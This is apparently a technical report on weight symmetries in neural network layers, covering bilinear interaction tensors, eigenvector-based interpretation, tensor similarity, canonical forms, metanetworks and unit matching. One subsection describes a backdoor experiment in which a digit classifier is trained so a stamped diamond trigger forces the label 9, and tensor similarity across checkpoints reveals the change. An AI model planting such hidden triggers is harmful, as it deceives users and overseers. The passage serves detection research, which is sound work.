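A bilinear layer has more symmetries than a SwiGLU layer, but its function is simpler to specify. Every output is a quadratic polynomial in the input, and two quadratic polynomials are the same function only if their coefficients match.

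### The symmetries of one unit

We can rescale g_i and u_i independently, and we can also swap them, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. No other change preserves the contribution of a single nonzero unit, since a product of two linear functions determines its factors up to order and scale.

*Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows why a nonlinear gate rules out swapping the gate and value weights. If p is the gate pre-activation and q is the value, the swap requires σ(p)q = σ(q)p for all p and q. Then σ(p)/p must be the same for every nonzero p, which makes σ linear.

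We can swap the gate and value vectors in any subset of the units, so "gate" and "value" are only labels in a bilinear layer. Two layers with the same function may have the same vectors distributed differently between their gate and value matrices, so the layers can look unrelated when we compare their gate matrices.

### Units that share an outgoing direction

Suppose two units have the same outgoing vector a and together contribute a(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4). For any number t,

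x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 = (x_1 + tx_3)x_2 + x_3(x_4 − tx_2).

The two extra terms cancel, so the units on the right do the same job with different input vectors.

More generally, K units with the same outgoing vector a contribute a(p_1q_1 + … + p_Kq_K). The sum in parentheses is a single quadratic form in 2K numbers, and any linear change to those numbers that preserves the form leaves the layer's function unchanged. Since pq = ((p + q)/2)² − ((p − q)/2)², the form is a sum of K squares minus a sum of K others. The allowed changes therefore make up an indefinite orthogonal group, like the one for a quadratic layer with mixed signs. Its dimension is K(2K − 1), which is 190 for K = 10, and rescaling accounts for 10 of those dimensions.

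Units that share an input vector can also mix, as SwiGLU units with a common gate can. In a bilinear layer, the shared vector may be the gate in some units and the value in others.

Remixing can even change the number of units:

(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) = x_1² − x_2².

The left side is one bilinear unit. The right side is two units, each with its gate vector equal to its value vector, and with outgoing weights 1 and −1. The two units are not duplicates and neither has a zero weight vector, so a search for dead or duplicate units would miss that one unit is enough.

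*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of units a bilinear layer with one output needs to compute a given function. If the function is xᵀMx, where M is symmetric with n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues, the minimum is max(n₊, n₋). If every unit must have equal gate and value vectors, the minimum is n₊ + n₋.

This is because a sum of m products can be written as m squares minus m other squares, so it has at most m positive and m negative directions. One unit can cover one positive and one negative direction, as in the example, but x_1² + x_2² has two positive directions and so needs two units. With 768 inputs, 384 units are enough for any single output with equally many positive and negative eigenvalues.

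### The interaction tensor

To describe a layer without referring to its units, start with the matrix g_i u_iᵀ, whose entry in row j and column l is the coefficient with which unit i multiplies x_j by x_l. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part, which equals minus its transpose. For g = (1, 2) and u = (3, 4):

| matrix | rows | value at x = (2, 1) |
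|---|---|---|
| guᵀ | (3, 4) and (6, 8) | 40 |
| symmetric part | (3, 5) and (5, 8) | 40 |
| antisymmetric part | (0, −1) and (1, 0) | 0 |

The last entry is zero for every input. If Aᵀ = −A, then the scalar xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Pearce and colleagues use this argument to discard the antisymmetric part. Swapping g and u transposes guᵀ, which reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part and leaves the symmetric part unchanged.

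Let S_i = ½(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ) be the symmetric matrix of unit i. The *interaction tensor* T combines these matrices with the outgoing weights:

T_kjl = Σ_i a_ik (S_i)_jl.

Output k of the layer is the sum of T_kjl x_j x_l over all j and l. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their interaction tensors are equal. Equal tensors obviously give equal functions. For the converse, we can read every entry of the tensor from the function. Let e_j be the input with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and let T_jl be the vector of entries T_kjl for all outputs k:

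- f(e_j) = T_jj
- f(e_j + e_l) = T_jj + 2T_jl + T_ll, so T_jl = ½(f(e_j + e_l) − f(e_j) − f(e_l)).

Mathematicians call this step *polarisation*. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form, which matches polynomials of any degree with symmetric tensors.

The result holds for all weights, not just generic ones, and the two layers can have different widths. With 512 input dimensions, the outputs at 131,328 suitably chosen points determine the whole function. Because f(cx) = c²f(x), the outputs for all inputs of one fixed nonzero norm also determine it. If the gate and value branches have biases, we can append a constant 1 to the input and treat the biases as extra weights. The scaling rule then fails, but the function and the tensor for the extended input still determine each other.

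### When the tensor determines the units

The tensor fixes the function, but someone interpreting a network may want the individual units. Each unit contributes to the tensor its outgoing vector times a symmetric matrix of rank at most two. If we can recover each contribution, we know each unit up to its two rescalings and its swap.

A *block-term decomposition* writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the outer product of a vector and a low-rank matrix. Kruskal's condition for power activations covers the simpler case where every matrix has rank one. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) collects and extends conditions under which a block-term decomposition is unique.

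The tensor does not determine the weights in two simple cases. If two outgoing vectors are proportional, we can replace their units with a different pair that makes the same total contribution. And if the matrices S_i are linearly dependent, with Σ c_i S_i = 0, we can add c_i w to each a_i for any vector w without changing the tensor. The second case applies to any layer that contains the units (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2), x_1² and x_2², whatever their outgoing vectors are, because the first unit equals x_1² − x_2².

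When no two outgoing vectors are proportional and all 2n input vectors are linearly independent, the decomposition is unique and we can compute it from eigenvalues. Suppose the outputs are x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 and x_1x_2 + 3x_3x_4, with matrices Q_1 and Q_2. Then Q_1⁻¹Q_2 is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the eigenvectors for each eigenvalue span the plane that contains one unit's gate and value vectors. The second output prevents remixing, because the earlier change with t would add −2tx_2x_3 to it.

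The decomposition is also unique under a weaker requirement. It is enough that every S_i has rank two, the outgoing vectors are linearly independent, and 2κ ≥ n + 2, where κ is the largest number such that the input vectors of any κ units are linearly independent. Transformer MLPs usually fail this requirement, because they have several times as many hidden units as outputs, and the outgoing vectors can't be linearly independent when n exceeds the number of outputs.

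A theorem from algebraic geometry covers wide layers. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, study sums of building blocks from a family that stays the same under a group of coordinate changes. They don't mention bilinear layers, but their result applies to them:

1. With d inputs and K outputs, a unit has K + 2d weights. Its two rescalings leave N = K + 2d − 2 numbers that matter.
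2. The interaction tensor has D = K·d(d + 1)/2 independent entries.
3. The theorem shows that sums of up to D/N − N generic units have no continuous redundancy beyond the rescalings.
4. A further theorem, by Massarenti and Mella, turns this into uniqueness for one unit fewer. It requires that the small changes available to a single unit determine that unit up to finitely many choices, which is true for bilinear units with at least two outputs.

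The bilinear layers in Pearce and colleagues' small language model have 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, so N = 1,534 and D = 67,239,936.

| requirement | largest number of units at width 512 |
|---|---|
| all input vectors linearly independent | 256 |
| outgoing vectors linearly independent and 2κ ≥ n + 2 | 510 |
| generic weights, by the theorem of Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 42,298 |
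| no more free numbers than tensor entries | 43,833 |

A layer with more units than the limit in the last row must have a continuous family of equivalents beyond the rescalings. The theorem's bound is close to that limit, and 2,048 units is far below both. A generic layer of this size is therefore identifiable up to permutations, swaps and two rescalings per unit. Its function depends on 3,141,632 numbers, the 3,145,728 weights minus two scales per unit. The tensor has about 21 times as many entries as the layer has weights, so most tensors of this shape don't come from any layer with 2,048 units.

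This doesn't settle the question for a trained layer. Training could make some units' outgoing vectors nearly proportional, and those units would then be close to being able to mix. The conditions we can check on given weights apply only up to 510 units, and the generic theorem doesn't give a method for finding the units.

### Reading the tensor through eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues analyse the tensor without trying to recover the units. They choose an output direction y, such as the one that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5, and combine the layer's outputs into the single number y·f(x). This number equals xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_i (y·a_i)S_i is a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues λ_j give

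y·f(x) = Σ_j λ_j(v_j·x)².

Permuting, rescaling, swapping or remixing the hidden units leaves Q the same, so its eigenvectors don't depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training reached. Their signs are still arbitrary, and eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can be rotated among themselves.

Eigenvectors are usually not the input vectors of any unit. A unit that computes x_1x_2 has the input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the eigenvectors of its matrix are (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue ½ and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −½. If only x_1 is active, the squared terms from the two eigenvectors cancel. If both inputs are active with the same sign, the positive term is larger. A pair of large eigenvalues with opposite signs can therefore work like a logical AND.

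Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. To get meaningful output directions, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. One feature was active on words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words after a negation. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancelled. When a negation feature was also present, the positive eigenvector dominated. The two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

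The wider evidence on rank is encouraging but depends on the output directions:

- **Digits.** Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, kept only 10 of up to 300 eigenvectors for each digit in a classifier of handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%.
- **Language.** In three language models, one eigenvector predicted the activation of an autoencoder feature with an average correlation of about 0.65, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features exceeded 0.75.
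- **Autoencoder training.** In one of these models, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

The language model's weights were the same throughout the last comparison, so a low-rank result depends on the chosen features as well as on the layer. Two autoencoders with equally good reconstruction error can lead to very different descriptions of the same layer.

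The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 for digit classifiers of the same size. In the earlier paper, the best matches to each leading eigenvector of a model of width 300 had similarities of about 0.9 in models of the same width and between 0.5 and 0.6 in models of width 30. None of these comparisons required matching hidden units first.

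They did require common input coordinates, which pixels provide. Eigenvectors depend on lengths and angles in the layer's input space. If we stretch one input coordinate and compensate in every g_i and u_i, the new eigenvectors are generally not the old ones with that coordinate stretched. The digit classifiers have a linear embedding between the pixels and the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues compute eigenvectors in the embedding's coordinates, then project them back to pixels. Their results therefore still depend on the arbitrary choice of embedding coordinates, though not on the arbitrary choice of hidden units.

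In another test, where the right answer was known, a classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled either one particular picture of the digit 1 or its photographic negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. One eigenvector is enough for both cases because its overlap with the image is squared, so strong positive and strong negative overlaps have the same effect. Squaring also means that one eigenvector can stand for two unrelated patterns. Pearce and colleagues add that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but the patterns a model uses may not be, so they expect interpretation to get harder when many eigenvalues matter.

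### Measuring how similar two layers are

Equality of tensors is a yes-or-no test, and two trained networks almost never pass it exactly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues turn it into a score called *tensor similarity*, which is the cosine of the angle between two interaction tensors treated as long vectors. We don't need to build the tensors, because their inner product is

½ Σ_i Σ_j (a_i·a′_j)[(g_i·g′_j)(u_i·u′_j) + (g_i·u′_j)(u_i·g′_j)],

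where the primes mark the second layer. Swapping g_i and u_i only exchanges the two terms in the square brackets.

For the layers (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) and x_1² − x_2², the sum is 2. The inner product of each layer with itself is also 2, so the similarity is 2/2 = 1. We couldn't compute an ordinary cosine between their weights, because the second layer has twice as many.

The score equals 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Different versions of the score can share this property but grade other pairs of layers differently. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer a version in which the inner product of two layers is the average inner product of their outputs over standard normal inputs. Under this Gaussian version, x_1² and x_2² have similarity 1/3, rather than 0 as in the plain version, because their outputs are never negative.

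For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the score layer by layer and symmetrise each layer's tensor separately, because symmetrising the whole network's tensor would take too much computation. A score of 1 still implies that the functions are proportional, but proportional functions can score below 1. For example, one two-layer network can compute x_1x_2 and then square it, while another computes x_1² and x_2² and then multiplies them. Both compute x_1²x_2², yet the layer-by-layer formula gives them a similarity of 0.

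#### Detecting a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model with one bilinear layer to read house-number digits, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The model then answered 9 on 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

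They then compared checkpoints saved before and after the change. The table shows the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between the periods, so a larger number means a clearer difference between the periods.

| what they compared | size of the break |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| raw weights, by cosine | 0.15 |
| interaction tensors | 0.24 |
| the part of the tensors for digit 9 | 0.43 |
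| outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images gave the clearest signal, but using them requires knowing the trigger. The tensors showed a change without any images and indicated which digit was affected, but the method needed earlier checkpoints for comparison and didn't identify the diamond.

#### Following a network through training

The second experiment concerned *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. A bilinear layer with 64 hidden units learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Comparing every checkpoint with every other gave three blocks of similar checkpoints, corresponding to initialisation, memorisation and the network's eventual solution. The tensors kept changing after accuracy on new pairs had jumped to 100%, and the periodic patterns the network uses for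 addition settled only near the end of training.

#### What the score assumes about inputs

Tensor similarity takes into account all directions of input space, including those that never occur in real data. To find out how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small layers to find the second-largest of four numbers, with inputs from nine distributions. The score's correlation with the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had no effect on the result but still counted in the score.

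Without biases, a bilinear layer can't tell an input from its negative, because f(−x) = f(x). This limit showed in the same experiment, where accuracy stalled at about 50% or lower on the six distributions that were symmetric around zero.

### Networks without an interaction tensor

Both methods need layers with no nonlinearity except multiplication. To compute tensor similarity for a whole transformer, we would have to replace softmax attention as well as the MLP's activation, and mainstream models make neither change. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested had two layers of attention built from products and no MLPs. For a SwiGLU layer, the interaction tensor fixes only f(x) + f(−x). *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that we can still stack the gate, value and down matrices into a three-index array, but that this array only stores the matrices and plays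 no part in the computation.

Pearce and colleagues report a way to obtain bilinear layers with less computation than training from scratch, which the survey describes as necessary. They started with TinyLlama, a trained SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually lowered the slope β in its Swish gates from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of text, which made the gates linear. They then trained it on another 280 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of training with normal gates, and the gap was still shrinking.

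In six-layer models trained from scratch on the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the gap narrowed to 1.337 versus 1.336, because the bilinear models ran faster and processed more data.

Another option is to leave the network as it is and approximate its ordinary MLPs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) does this with a quadratic polynomial, which has an interaction tensor and therefore eigenvectors. The eigenvectors describe the approximation exactly, but they describe the original layer only as well as the polynomial fits it.

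## How can a network's weights be put into a standard form?

A *standard form*, or *canonical form*, is one representative chosen by a fixed rule from each set of equivalent weights. Two networks can then be compared through their representatives. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also require inequivalent weights to have different representatives.

### A recipe for each activation

A ReLU unit has one free positive scale, and there are two natural ways to fix it. We can divide the incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming vector and multiply the outgoing weights by it, so that the incoming length becomes 1. Or we can choose the scale at which the incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths, which also minimises the sum of their squares. For unit 1 of the two-unit ReLU network from the start of the report:

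| version | incoming weights | bias | outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1, 1) | −2 | 3 |
| incoming length 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | −1.41 | 4.24 |
| equal lengths | (1.46, 1.46) | −2.91 | 2.06 |

In a deeper network, setting the incoming lengths to 1 rescales the next layer's incoming weights, so we start at the first layer and work forwards. Making each neuron's incoming and outgoing lengths equal takes repeated passes, because adjusting one layer changes the lengths in neighbouring layers.

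We then sort the units by the first entry of their incoming vectors, using later entries to break ties. We sort after rescaling because the order would otherwise depend on the units' scales.

*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a two-step standard form for ReLU networks that uses alignment instead of sorting. It first reorders each network's units to match a single reference network, then sets the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors to 1. Setting the lengths removes the scaling freedom exactly, but the reordering removes the permutation freedom only approximately because alignment algorithms don't find exact solutions. For classifiers, the method also fixes the size of the last layer's weights, which changes the outputs but not the predicted class. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise normalises ReLU weights before comparing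 networks.

Other activations need different steps before sorting:

| activation | what to fix in each unit before sorting |
|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU | nothing |
| tanh | sign of the incoming vector |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | length and sign of the value vector |
| ReGLU | length of the gate vector, length and sign of the value vector |
| bilinear | lengths and signs of both input vectors, and which of them comes first |

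For a bilinear layer, we can instead store the interaction tensor, which involves no arbitrary choices and is the same for all equivalent weights. But it takes more space, about 21 times as much as the weights in the earlier example with 512 inputs.

### A SwiGLU layer, step by step

The table shows two versions of a SwiGLU layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Version B swaps the units of version A and rescales their value vectors by ½ and −2.

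| version | unit | gate | value | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| A | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−6, 8) | (1, 0) |
| B | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| B | 2 | (1, 2) | (−6, −8) | (−1, −0.5) |
| standard form | 1 | (−1, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | (−10, 0) |
| standard form | 2 | (1, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) | (10, 5) |

Starting from version A:

1. **Fix the lengths.** The value vectors have lengths 5 and 10. Dividing by these gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and multiplying the down vectors by them gives (10, 5) and (10, 0).
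2. **Fix the signs.** We want the first nonzero entry of each value vector to be positive. Unit 2 breaks this rule, so we negate its value and down vectors.
3. **Sort.** Unit 2 has the smaller first gate entry, so it moves to the front.

Version B leads to the same result. At the input (0, 1), all three versions output (19.94, 7.05). In a transformer with RMSNorm, we would first multiply the learned gains into the gate and value weights, as when computing cosines.

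### Where standard forms fail

A tiny change in the weights can cause a large change in the standard form. Suppose units are sorted by their first gate entry, and two of them have entries of 0.500 and 0.501. Raising 0.500 to 0.502 swaps the two units, along with their value and down vectors, although the function barely changes. If a unit moves from the front of the list to the back, every other unit shifts by one place.

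Exact ties are also common in stored weights. The 16-bit format BF16 can represent only 128 numbers from 0.5 up to 1. If a layer has 2,048 units and their sorting entries follow a standard normal distribution, two or three units on average share each of these numbers.

No sorting rule avoids this problem. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* notes that any continuous map from weights to permutations is constant, so the permutation that sorts the units must jump whenever it changes. The sorted weights have to jump too. Suppose two GELU units have incoming vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the same outgoing weight, and both vectors gradually rotate by half a turn. The units end up with each other's vectors, so the layer's standard form must be the same as before. But if the form had changed continuously, it would have followed each unit through the rotation and would now list them in the opposite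 order.

Sign rules have the same weakness. Under the rule in the example, a value vector of (0.01, 1) stays as it is, while (−0.01, 1) becomes (0.01, −1).

Normalisation also fails for a dead ReLU unit, one whose incoming weights are all zero, because no rescaling gives a zero vector length 1. We can delete the unit and add its constant contribution to the output bias, but nearly dead units are still a problem because normalising can move almost identical vectors far apart. For example, the incoming vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* illustrates the case of weights that are exactly zero with the function abx, where a and b are the weights. If neither weight is zero, rescaling connects all the weight settings that compute the same function. But the settings (a, b) = (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0) all compute zero, and no rescaling turns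 one into another.

Standard forms based on permutations and rescalings also miss the rarer equivalences. The GELU layers f and g from the earlier example of joint sign flips compute the same function, but their incoming vectors still differ after sorting. Sorting doesn't merge duplicate units either. For GELU and SiLU networks with one hidden layer, the class totals and remainder in the test by Theiss and colleagues identify all equivalent weights. *Interfaces and Modules* calls equivalences that depend on particular weight values accidental symmetries and doesn't try to remove them.

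The interaction tensor of a bilinear layer avoids all these problems. Its entries are polynomials in the weights, so they change continuously, and dead or duplicate units need no special treatment.

### Building the symmetry into a model

People often want a standard form so that they can use weights as input to another network, called a *metanetwork*. For example, a metanetwork may predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights, without test data. Instead of standardising the weights first, we can design the metanetwork so that equivalent weights always give the same prediction. If the metanetwork outputs edited weights, equivalent inputs should give equivalent outputs.

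Averages over hidden units don't depend on their order, so they handle permutations without sorting. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) distinguishes metanetworks that use specially constrained layers from those that treat the input network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges.

Early designs of both kinds handled only permutations. In 2024, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues added rescaling to the graph approach, and *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* added it to the constrained-layer approach with a model called Monomial-NFN. In the middle of a deep ReLU network, rescaling the units multiplies each weight by the factor of the unit it enters divided by the factor of the unit it leaves. Adding two such weights would mix different factors, so a linear layer of Monomial-NFN can only multiply each one by a learned number. For predictions, later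 stages remove the scale, average over the units, and pass the result to an ordinary MLP.

This constraint saves parameters but limits what the model can express. Monomial-NFN used at most half as many parameters as HNP, a permutation-only design, but each of its linear layers updates a middle weight without using any other weight.

Even these models use standard forms internally. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues remove a positive scale by dividing a vector x by its length. Choosing a standard sign is harder, so they avoid the choice by applying a small network to both x and −x and adding the results.

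#### What handling rescaling adds

*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* compared how well several designs rank small convolutional ReLU classifiers by accuracy. The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The last column shows the scores after adding copies of the classifiers with randomly permuted and rescaled units.

| design | handles rescaling | original networks | with factors up to 10,000 |
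|---|---|---|---|
| HNP | no | 0.926 | 0.601 |
| NP, a smaller relative of HNP | no | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| graph network | no | 0.897 | 0.851 |
| Monomial-NFN | yes | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| quasi-equivariant Monomial-NFN | yes | 0.926 | 0.924 |

Handling rescaling brought no advantage over HNP on the original networks. It protected against extreme rescaling, but HNP still scored 0.891 with factors of up to 1,000. The quasi-equivariant version requires only that equivalent inputs give equivalent outputs, without fixing how the outputs are rescaled. This freedom improved the scores slightly and increased the number of parameters by 3.9%.

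Training a permutation-only metanetwork on rescaled copies doesn't replace building in the scaling symmetry. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried this on ReLU classifiers, the scores of three such metanetworks fell from 0.901–0.927 to 0.847–0.891. The same training had helped in their test on sine networks, where the extra freedom is only a sign flip. A likely reason is that random initialisation makes both signs of a sine unit equally common but gives ReLU units similar scales, so a collection of ordinary ReLU networks contains few extreme rescalings that could affect a metanetwork's predictions.

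Later work shows that other design choices can matter as much. The encoder in *Interfaces and Modules* handles only permutations, but it identified clothing items from sine networks with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for the best model by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues. These results aren't directly comparable, because the encoder also received the sine networks' activations on 64 learned inputs, while the older model used only the weights. On convolutional classifiers, the older model did slightly better, with a τ of 0.941 against 0.933.

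Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, tested how much metanetworks gain from handling a continuous symmetry of attention. They trained metanetworks to predict the mixture of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia that a small language model had been trained on. The error was 0.1236 for the version that handled all invertible changes of basis within attention heads, 0.1238 for the version that handled only permutations, and 0.1695 for an earlier graph design. Neither new version handles the rescaling of MLP units. For that, Wolanowsky and colleagues suggest putting the weights into a standard form first.

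*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* takes this mixed approach to generating weights for new networks. It uses a standard form for the scale and a graph network for the permutations, because alignment is only approximate. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) omits the alignment step.

### Choosing the version that compresses best

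We can also choose a representative for a practical purpose, such as reducing file size. Koike-Akino searched among equivalent versions of a language model for the one that an ordinary compression program could shrink the most. The search covered permutations and power-of-two rescalings of SwiGLU units, along with similar changes in attention.

The search saved only 14,416 bytes out of about 208 MB (0.007%) for SmolLM2-135M, and 14,205 bytes out of about 560 MB for the 360-million-parameter version. Koike-Akino had first optimised the smaller model's modules separately. The estimated saving was 67,971 bytes, but only 6,194 remained when the whole model was compressed together. Measuring the whole file during the search raised the saving to 14,416 bytes.

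Reordering a layer's units can't save much storage. A layer with 2,048 units has 2,048! possible orders, so the order carries at most about 2.4 kB of information. Shazeer's SwiGLU layer has this width, and its weights take up 9.4 MB at two bytes each.

Koike-Akino suggests that trained models may also have little hidden redundancy of this kind to remove. On a natural series of fine-tuning checkpoints, the search saved 97 bytes out of 60.57 MB. In a check on a synthetic series of checkpoints scrambled by changes of basis, the same search removed 3,418 of 6,162 bytes.

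The paper's headline saving of 23.4%, for the 360-million-parameter model, comes from changing the function slightly. The method rounds off the low-order bits of weights or sets small weights to zero, and limits how far the model's predictions may move. With the limit that gave this saving, perplexity on the LAMBADA word-prediction test (lower is better) rose by 5.0%. A slightly stricter limit saved 23.3% and raised perplexity by 2.4%.

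## How are the hidden units of two networks matched, and how well do they match?

A standard form is a poor way to compare separately trained networks, because small differences in the weights can put similar units in very different orders. It works better to pair the units directly, by giving every possible pair, one unit from each network, a similarity score and finding the permutation with the highest total score. This is the *assignment problem*, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units, n, without trying all n! permutations.

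The scores can come from activations or from weights. *Activation matching* runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates the activations of each pair of units. *Weight matching* compares the units' incoming and outgoing weights, so it needs no data.

Li and Shen trace weight matching to *Git Re-Basin*, a 2022 paper by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa on merging networks. For one hidden layer, the method picks the permutation that maximises the sum of the inner products between paired units' weights. This also minimises the squared distance between the two networks' weights, because permuting the units doesn't change the norm of either set.

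In a deeper network, one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the best permutation for a layer depends on the permutations of its neighbours. The method fixes all the permutations but one, solves for that one, moves to another layer, and repeats until no permutation changes. No step can lower the total, but the procedure may stop before it reaches the best overall solution.

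In a transformer, the hidden layers of different MLPs interact only through the residual stream, so Li and Shen first use a single rotation to align the two models' residual streams. They then match the attention heads and the hidden units of each MLP. They note that these steps can be repeated because each affects the others.

### An example where raw weights give the wrong match

Networks A and B are ReLU networks without biases. Network B contains the units of network A in a different order, with their incoming weights multiplied by 0.2, 5 and 10.

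| unit | incoming weights | outgoing weight | copy of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 2 | |
| A2 | (3, 4) | 1 | |
| A3 | (0, 2) | 1 | |
| B1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | A2 |
| B2 | (0, 10) | 0.2 | A3 |
| B3 | (10, 0) | 0.2 | A1 |

The raw score of a pair of hidden units is the inner product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights. The scale-free score is the cosine between their incoming weight vectors.

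| | raw, B1 | raw, B2 | raw, B3 | cosine, B1 | cosine, B2 | cosine, B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 10 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 6.6 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The correct pairs (A1 with B3, A2 with B1, A3 with B2) have a raw total of 40.6. But the highest raw total is 61.0, which pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B3. B3's long vector points in the same direction as A1's but has a larger inner product with A2's. With cosines, the correct pairs reach the maximum possible total of 3.

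The raw scores also show why we need an assignment algorithm. If we always took the largest remaining score, we would start with 40.2 and end with a total of only 51.0.

Before averaging the two networks' weights, we have to pair their units correctly and rescale B's units to match A's. At x = (1, 0), both networks output 5, but if we pair the units correctly without rescaling them, the averaged network outputs 11.45.

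### A score for each activation

A good score for matching hidden units should ignore the weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged for the given activation, and no others. In the table, primes mark the unit from the second network.

| activation | score for a pair of units |
|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU | w·w′ + bb′ + a·a′ |
| tanh | absolute value of the same sum |
| ReLU | the same sum, after rescaling both units to incoming length 1 |
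| SwiGLU, GEGLU | g·g′ + (u·u′)(a·a′) |
| ReGLU | the same, after rescaling both gates to length 1 |
| bilinear | (a·a′)[(g·g′)(u·u′) + (g·u′)(u·g′)] |

If one network is an exact reordered and rescaled copy of the other, the correct pairing has the highest total under each of these scores. The bilinear score is the contribution of one pair of units to tensor similarity, up to a factor of ½.

For SwiGLU, we compare the gates directly because their lengths and signs matter. We can compare the value and down vectors only through the product (u·u′)(a·a′), which is the inner product of the matrices auᵀ and a′u′ᵀ. For example, suppose one unit has gate (1, 2), value (3, 4) and down vector (2, 1), and an equivalent unit has the same gate, value (−6, −8) and down vector (−1, −0.5). Adding the three inner products gives 5 − 50 − 2.5 = −47.5, as if the units were opposites. The score in the table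 is 5 + (−50)(−2.5) = 130, the same as the first unit's score with itself. The two terms in this score can differ greatly in size, so we would also have to choose how to weight them.

Activation matching needs fewer adjustments, because multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant doesn't change their correlations with other units' activations. For tanh, SwiGLU and bilinear units, whose signs are arbitrary, we can use the absolute value of the correlation. Correlations can also make sense for GELU units with large pre-activations, which behave almost like ReLU units.

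Some comparisons avoid pairing units. A *relative representation* describes a hidden vector by its cosines with the hidden vectors of a fixed set of reference inputs. Reordering the units doesn't change these cosines, but rescaling individual units does. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, remove the effect of rescaling by first subtracting each unit's mean over a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. The modified method loses the original's exact invariance to general rotations.

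### How well independently trained networks match

The Hungarian algorithm always returns a best match, even if the units have nothing in common. To measure how good the match is, Godfrey and colleagues used *stitching*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, joined the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a stitching layer, and then trained only that layer. The *stitching penalty* is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the stitched one.

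If two networks differ only by transformations in the ReLU intertwiner group, a stitching layer that can only permute and positively rescale units can join them with no loss of accuracy. In 32 pairs of five-layer convolutional networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%, such a layer kept the accuracy loss below about 10 percentage points at all but one activation layer. A stitching layer that could apply any linear map nearly matched the original accuracy.

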